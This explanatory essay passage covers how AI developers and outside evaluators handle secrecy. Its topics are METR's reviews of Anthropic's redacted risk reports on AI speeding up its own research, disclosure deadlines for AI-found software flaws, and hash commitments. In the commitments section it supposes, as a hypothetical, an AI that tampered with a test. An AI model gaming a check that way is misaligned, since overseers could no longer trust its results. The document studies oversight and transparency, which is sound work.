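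In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for the model Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, and METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria, including how much they covered. It reviewed the version of 11 February and a later one received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. Readers couldn't see what Anthropic had removed, but a reviewer who had seen it told them whether the redactions seemed fair.

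METR's May 2026 review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems that speed up AI research shows that a company can withhold a lot without redacting anything. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any particular redactions, yet METR (2026) reports that the section relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. This kind of omission is harder to notice than a blacked-out passage, because a summary of an unpublished survey looks complete. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

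METR examined the argument and concluded that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR published this about a company whose cooperation it needed, which is some evidence of its independence.

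In another arrangement, METR wrote separate private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could include in a joint public report, but had no editorial control over the rest of that report.

### METR's assessment of 5 November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI models were speeding up the company's research. If models help build better models, which then help more, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

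The access was unusually deep. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received:

- test scores for unreleased models, with samples of the tasks;
- figures on computing power and on the efficiency of training methods;
- records of which staff had contributed to which advances;
- internal surveys and analyses;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, whose agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics.

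Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. They probably understood the subject better than anyone else at the company, but METR was relying on employees of the company it was assessing.

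Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were really 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that when METR varied its assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

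METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The scores for those models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Models 2, 3 and 4, as they were called, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anyone following only Anthropic's product launches would not have known about them.

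METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to Anthropic's use of AI, though it called this number very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Brinsa reports that in informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them roughly 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had answered casually and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Both figures could still be right. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work of improving a model 12 times faster and leaves the rest, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. If the steps follow one another, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/12) times faster, which equals 2 when *f* is about 55%.

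METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. After a two-day visit, it might have settled on one of the views it later gave up.

The index could also be wrong in either direction. It favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if AI is about to take over more of the research.

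### The redactions and the argument over them

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR did so, and wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

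This agreement was separate from the third tier, which limits redactions to narrow categories. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the project began well before the company's plan to bring evaluators inside. So the November report offers little evidence of how the newer terms will work.

To help readers, METR included a table of important evidence that it could or couldn't discuss. It said that this table, or an explanation elsewhere in the text, covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Even that was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they were hiding. Thezvi's quotations and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* provide three examples of where METR had to stop:

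| Subject | What METR could publish | What Anthropic held back |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | An overall estimate of about 2, and the index's 1.9 | Some of the more detailed estimates |
| Possible bottlenecks | That METR saw no significant one for the next year | The analysis behind that judgement |
| METR's access | A summary list | A detailed description of the data |

METR complained that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal for such an important question. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders would have lost little by reading only the conclusion if the evidence had been clear, but other experts might have interpreted this evidence differently, and they can't do so without seeing it. They also can't see why some of METR's team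 disagreed with the rest.

McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

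The roadmap argument is plausible for training methods. If one technique accounts for much of the speedup, naming it could save a rival months. The argument is weaker for the general finding that heavy use of AI can roughly double the pace of progress. That finding is probably the most useful news for a competitor, and Anthropic let METR publish it. For the analysis of bottlenecks, the argument's strength is in between, because the analysis could help rivals decide where to spend money but could also help regulators learn how long they have to prepare.

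McCandlish also gave two reasons for the same redactions, and only one concerns safety. Anthropic was preparing to go public later that month. Readers can't tell which passages it removed to slow other developers down and which it removed to protect its lead, and some may have served both purposes. Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by labelling each redaction with its reason and letting METR say whether it agreed.

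Thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed the minds of people who started out sceptical. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It discloses any conflicts of interest it can't avoid. These facts make it less likely that METR shaded its conclusion to please Anthropic, but they don't let an outsider check whether it interpreted the evidence correctly.

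### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published a second document on 5 November, a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In it, METR pointed out a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately.

In its public report, released on 14 August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim in similar terms. Brinsa, a commentator on METR's review, says that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by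 a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence was probably true, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR's later estimate of a doubling doesn't contradict it, because Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress in October with its progress a year or more earlier. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have made the work 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times faster. This assumes that AI had contributed nothing to the old pace, which is unlikely to be quite right.

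But the sentence could still mislead a reader. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fits 1.2 as well as 1.97. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone with that expectation could read Anthropic's sentence and see no reason to change their mind.

The wording also made an uncertain estimate sound certain. Suppose the estimate was 1.97, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.3. The true figure would then have a 46% chance of being above 2. Anthropic suspected the estimate was too high, but even if that lowered its best guess to 1.85, the chance would still be 31%.

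Anthropic might reply that it told readers the speedup was significant, and that the doubt it expressed privately was about whether its estimate was too high or too low. That is fair, and nothing in Brinsa's account shows that the company meant to mislead anyone. But the vaguer wording doesn't seem to have protected anything. "Our best estimate is just under 2, and it may be higher" would have given a rival no method to copy. Of everything Anthropic withheld, this seems the hardest to justify on safety grounds.

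The gap became known only because METR could read both versions, and it took nearly 12 weeks to emerge. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five and a half months. An evaluator that reads the private version before the public one is released could suggest a better sentence in time to matter.

### OpenAI's redactions of the Hugging Face inquiry

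The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was a harder test for an evaluator, because OpenAI needed to explain an incident that had already embarrassed it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, expected to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

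OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the two nonprofits' report. The nonprofits said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

On that account, the redactions did less damage than Anthropic's did in November, when the missing evidence was central. But Reuters reports that METR and Redwood also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Readers could not have detected this influence from the redactions. Emphasis and tone matter too, since most people will read only a summary of the report.

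Their worry was reasonable, because OpenAI had no obligation to give them access. An evaluator that depends on invitations has to think about whether it will be invited again, however honest its staff are. A company can reduce this pressure by agreeing, before anyone knows what an incident will reveal, that a named evaluator will investigate every serious incident.

### Redactions under California law

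A law can replace some of these negotiations. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish certain safety documents, including a report on each new model, and it lets them redact those documents where necessary to protect:

- their trade secrets;
- their cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

Developers may also redact what other laws require them to keep private. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the original text for five years.

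The duty to explain is useful, and so is the duty to keep the original, which lets an investigator compare the two versions later. But the developer decides what to withhold without needing anyone's approval, and "trade secrets" is a broad category that could cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The rules apply to documents the developer publishes to comply with the law, so they don't appear to cover an outside evaluator's report. The developer must report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require it to use any.

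SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk would be hard to apply to a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2". The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic could point out that the sentence was accurate and that it had let METR read the private version.

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four measures. It doesn't specify how evaluators should work or what a company may remove from their reports.

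### Who else could read the full version

Anthropic could show the unredacted report to a few more people who don't depend on its goodwill, rather than publishing everything or asking readers to trust METR alone. A second evaluator could read it and say only whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. If the two agreed, readers would have two judgements to rely on instead of one, though evaluators with similar backgrounds might make the same mistake.

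Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission, could arrange something like this because it has the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report when thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time.

Legislators could also check what is withheld. After the November assessment, thezvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress can compel a company to hand over documents, and members could read them without publishing them. But dozens more people on a congressional committee and its staff would then know the information. Some would have political reasons to leak it, and few could interpret a training metric without help.

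Britain's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee summoned Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a hearing on 13 October 2026, partly to consider whether companies should have to submit their models for independent testing before release. Its chairman, Liam Byrne, wrote that the central issue was trust, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith told the committee at the hearing that the company considered its deployed models safe. METR's assessment three weeks later dealt largely with models that Anthropic had not deployed, so even an accurate answer about deployed models would have left out much of what METR was investigating.

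A Commons committee can formally call for documents, but it has little practical means of compelling a California company to supply them. It can agree to receive evidence in confidence, which would partly meet McCandlish's objection because rivals wouldn't see the roadmap. The company would still have to trust the committee's members and staff, and the committee would need a technical adviser who wasn't paid by the company.

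The engineer's employer could settle most of this before inviting outsiders in. It could name the official who will receive the unredacted report, and give each redaction a reason and a date on which it lapses unless the employer justifies it again. It could restore the library's name once most users have installed the fix, and a training method once rivals have clearly caught up. The protein design's redaction would have no end date, but the evaluator could still tell readers that it had seen the design and agreed with leaving it out.

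## Preparing for the secret to come out

A date for restoring the library's name is only useful if nobody else publishes the name first. An insider may talk, an intruder may read the logs, or someone else using a different AI may find the same flaw. The employer can use its existing estimate of when each fact will stop being sensitive as a deadline for its own preparations. For a software flaw, this mainly means getting a fix installed on people's machines.

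In 2026, Anthropic tried to do this for thousands of flaws at once. Its figures show that finding the flaws was much quicker than fixing them.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

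In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI may have been closer than that, as *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) cited a source who said in April that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies.

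At first, the partners had to keep their findings confidential. An Anthropic spokesperson said they had asked for this, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. A company has reason to keep its own flaws quiet, but the rule also covered flaws in software that other organisations used. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no entity should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

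Anthropic loosened the terms in May. Partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, software maintainers, journalists and the public, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which include allowing reasonable time for a fix and limiting details that would help an attacker. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that partners may also reveal their membership in the programme and share tools and code from it. But they share at their own discretion, so a hospital outside the programme still depends on a partner choosing to warn it.

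### A growing pile of unfixed flaws

Anthropic also searched open-source software itself, using its models. The table compares its May counts, reported by The Decoder (2026), with those Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
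| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Anthropic's count of patches rose by 532 in those 164 days, or about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no new ones.

The actual situation may be better than this. Anthropic can miss a patch when maintainers release it without announcing it. It also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. And the figures for the two dates aren't perfectly comparable, because by November Anthropic had found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

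Even so, people were clearly the bottleneck. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic acknowledges that it hadn't yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

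Businesses repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with a less capable model than Mythos. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that volunteers maintain most open-source software and have to work through a coordinated disclosure process. Helping those volunteers is therefore probably a better use of a head start than finding more flaws. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

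### Shorter disclosure deadlines

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the vendor and publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw and limits how long users are unaware of it. On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The table draws on Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

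| Event | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high-severity or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication of a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if maintainers don't reply | 30 days | 15 days |

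Anthropic may add 14 days if maintainers are making progress, and it allows itself other exceptions, such as for unusually complex repairs.

The company said it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days, because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If there is a 1% chance each day that somebody else discovers the flaw, the chance of discovery is 60% within 90 days and 26% within 30. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, the figures are 9% and 3%, and the longer deadline does little harm. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, is shortening its deadline for similar reasons, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

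A shorter disclosure deadline protects people only if the patch arrives sooner. Otherwise, attackers learn the details of the flaw while everyone is still exposed. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins, commenting on Project Zero's change, says maintainers may eventually "burn out and give up".

Anthropic has already had trouble meeting the 90-day deadline. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard launched, the security company VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed the deadline without being published. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were overdue. The extra time makes sense if a patch is close. But with thousands of flaws unfixed, Anthropic will probably often have to choose between extending a deadline and publishing a flaw that attackers can still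 use.

The deadline also starts only when Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainers. If nobody writes the report for months after the flaw is confirmed, no deadline applies during that time, although a stranger could find the flaw. The engineer's employer should therefore record both the date its AI found the flaw and the date of the report, and track how much time passes between them.

### Committing to a document without revealing it

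While a flaw is secret, outsiders can reasonably doubt that it exists. A cryptographic commitment lets an organisation show later that it had a particular document on a particular date. It uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one.

1. The employer writes a report on the flaw and saves it as a file.
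2. It runs the file through a public hash function, such as SHA-3.
3. It publishes the resulting string, called the hash, where other people can see and copy it.
4. Once the flaw is fixed, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run that file through the same function and check that the result matches the hash.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its SHA-3 hash, or to produce two different documents with the same hash. The employer therefore reveals almost nothing at the start and can't later replace the report with a better one.

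A short secret needs one more precaution. If the file says only "The model scored 83%", a rival can hash that sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The employer can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it.

Anthropic did use commitments for unpatched flaws. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of reports and exploits that they couldn't yet describe, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They listed the hashes under headings for broad kinds of target, such as web browsers. The headings revealed a little more than the hashes alone would have, because readers could learn from them that such flaws existed.

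By November, Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws had 7,349 entries. Each entry begins as a date and a hash of a report. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after reporting it, and the name of the software when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a revealed report against its hash. The report also contains a separate hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can publish the report without the code, and an evaluator who later receives the code can confirm that it is the original.

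A matching hash proves that someone had that exact text by the time the hash became public. The date beside an entry in Anthropic's ledger is weaker evidence, because it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. An outsider who wants to be sure of the date needs a copy of the page saved by someone other than Anthropic.

The hash doesn't prove that the text is true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the committed files could even be empty. If the text describes a software flaw, other people can find out whether the flaw was real by testing the old version of the program after the reveal. If it says that an AI is sentient, a matching hash shows only that somebody wrote this down.

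Commitments can also mislead readers when their author chooses which ones to reveal. Suppose the employer hashes one report that says its AI tampered with a test and another that says it didn't. It can later reveal the more convenient report and appear to have been right. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash from the ledger and by marking the entries it withdraws. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the report, readers see only the hash and the date, so they have to trust the company's claim that the report was a duplicate or a mistake.

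The method could also help with redacted reports. A developer that publishes a shortened safety report could publish a hash of the full version on the same day. An investigator who obtained the full version years later could then use the hash to check whether anyone had changed it.

### Confirm, deny, decline or publish

Suppose the secret gets out before the fix is ready. A post on a security forum correctly says that the employer's AI has found a hole in the compression library, but falsely adds that criminals have already used it against hospitals.

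If the employer confirmed the first claim, it would help users decide whether to take the post seriously, but it would also tell attackers that searching for the flaw is worth their time. A denial would help hide the flaw only until the maintainers released their fix. Everyone would then learn that the employer had lied and start to doubt its true statement about the attacks.

If the employer declines to comment, what people learn depends on how it has answered similar questions. Suppose they think a rumour of this kind has a 20% chance of being true. The table shows how a refusal changes their estimate, assuming the employer always declines when the rumour is true.

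| What the employer does with false rumours | Chance that a rumour is true after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Denies all of them | 100% |
| Declines to comment on a quarter and denies the rest | 50% |
| Declines to comment on all of them | 20% |

In the last case, the refusal reveals nothing because the employer would have said the same thing whatever the truth was. American intelligence agencies use this approach when they "neither confirm nor deny" that certain records exist. It's often called a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used in the 1970s to try to recover a sunken Soviet submarine.

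If the employer refuses every question, it can't deny the attacks on hospitals. It can avoid this by setting separate rules for separate subjects. It might never comment on whether its AI has found a flaw in a particular product, but always answer when asked whether it knows of an attack. It needs to adopt these rules before there is anything to hide, and follow them even when there isn't. If it first refuses to discuss flaws on the morning the post appears, people will assume that the post is right.

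The employer can also publish its own account early. This is usually the best choice once the important part has leaked, because further silence keeps the facts mainly from people who need them. It is a poor choice when the leak is vague, because the account could reveal more than the leak did. If the post had said only that the AI found "something serious", an account that named the library would have given attackers far more information.

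### The Mythos leak

Anthropic faced a version of this problem shortly before Project Glasswing began. In March 2026, a leak revealed that the company was developing a powerful new model, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026), which relays a report by Wired. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

After the leak, confirming that the model existed would have done the company much less harm than confirming anything about the flaws it had found. A rival would have learned little from it, particularly if OpenAI was already close to finishing a similar model.

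A denial would have been reckless. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so people at other companies would have known the denial was false. It would also have been exposed within weeks, just as Anthropic was asking readers to believe in thousands of flaws it couldn't show them. Refusing to comment would have been honest, and would have revealed nothing if the company always refused to discuss unreleased models.

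The leak could also have misled people. Someone who heard only that a powerful model was coming could easily have assumed that the public would soon be able to use it, and worried that criminals would too. Anthropic in fact restricted access, and once it had decided to do so, it could have corrected the mistake in one sentence without mentioning any flaws. When the leaked document is a draft, the company should also say which plans have changed, since readers may mistake an abandoned idea for a decision.

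### A drill for the first day

The engineer's employer can rehearse all this in an afternoon with an invented forum post. The people who would handle a real leak should take part, including someone authorized to approve a public statement.

1. **Establish what is out.** One person saves the post and compares each claim with the list of graded facts. Here, the library's name is out, but the exploit and the type of file that triggers the flaw are not. Staff shouldn't paste the missing details into a search engine or an outside AI to see whether they have spread. The employer also asks the maintainers whether they have seen any attacks, because an attack would justify a much shorter deadline.

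2. **Warn the people who are exposed.** The maintainers come first, since they may want to release a partial fix that day. Then the employer contacts hospitals and other large users. It no longer protects anyone by hiding the library's name from them. It can recommend a broad precaution, such as not opening compressed files from strangers, without saying which type of file is dangerous.

3. **Correct what is false without confirming more.** The employer might write: "Install the new version of this library as soon as it appears. We know of no attacks on hospitals." It should say this only after checking, and it should update the statement if the answer changes. When reporters ask how the AI found the flaw, it gives the same refusal as always. Every insider gets a copy of the statement.

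4. **Keep reporting channels open.** The employer will want to know who wrote the post, but an investigation can frighten staff into silence, as Korbak said had happened at OpenAI. On the same day, it should remind everyone in writing which officials and evaluators they may still contact. It should also name someone outside the investigation to take urgent reports. An employee may know that a copy of the exploit is on a lost laptop, and the employer needs to hear about it that afternoon, even if the employee is afraid of becoming a suspect.
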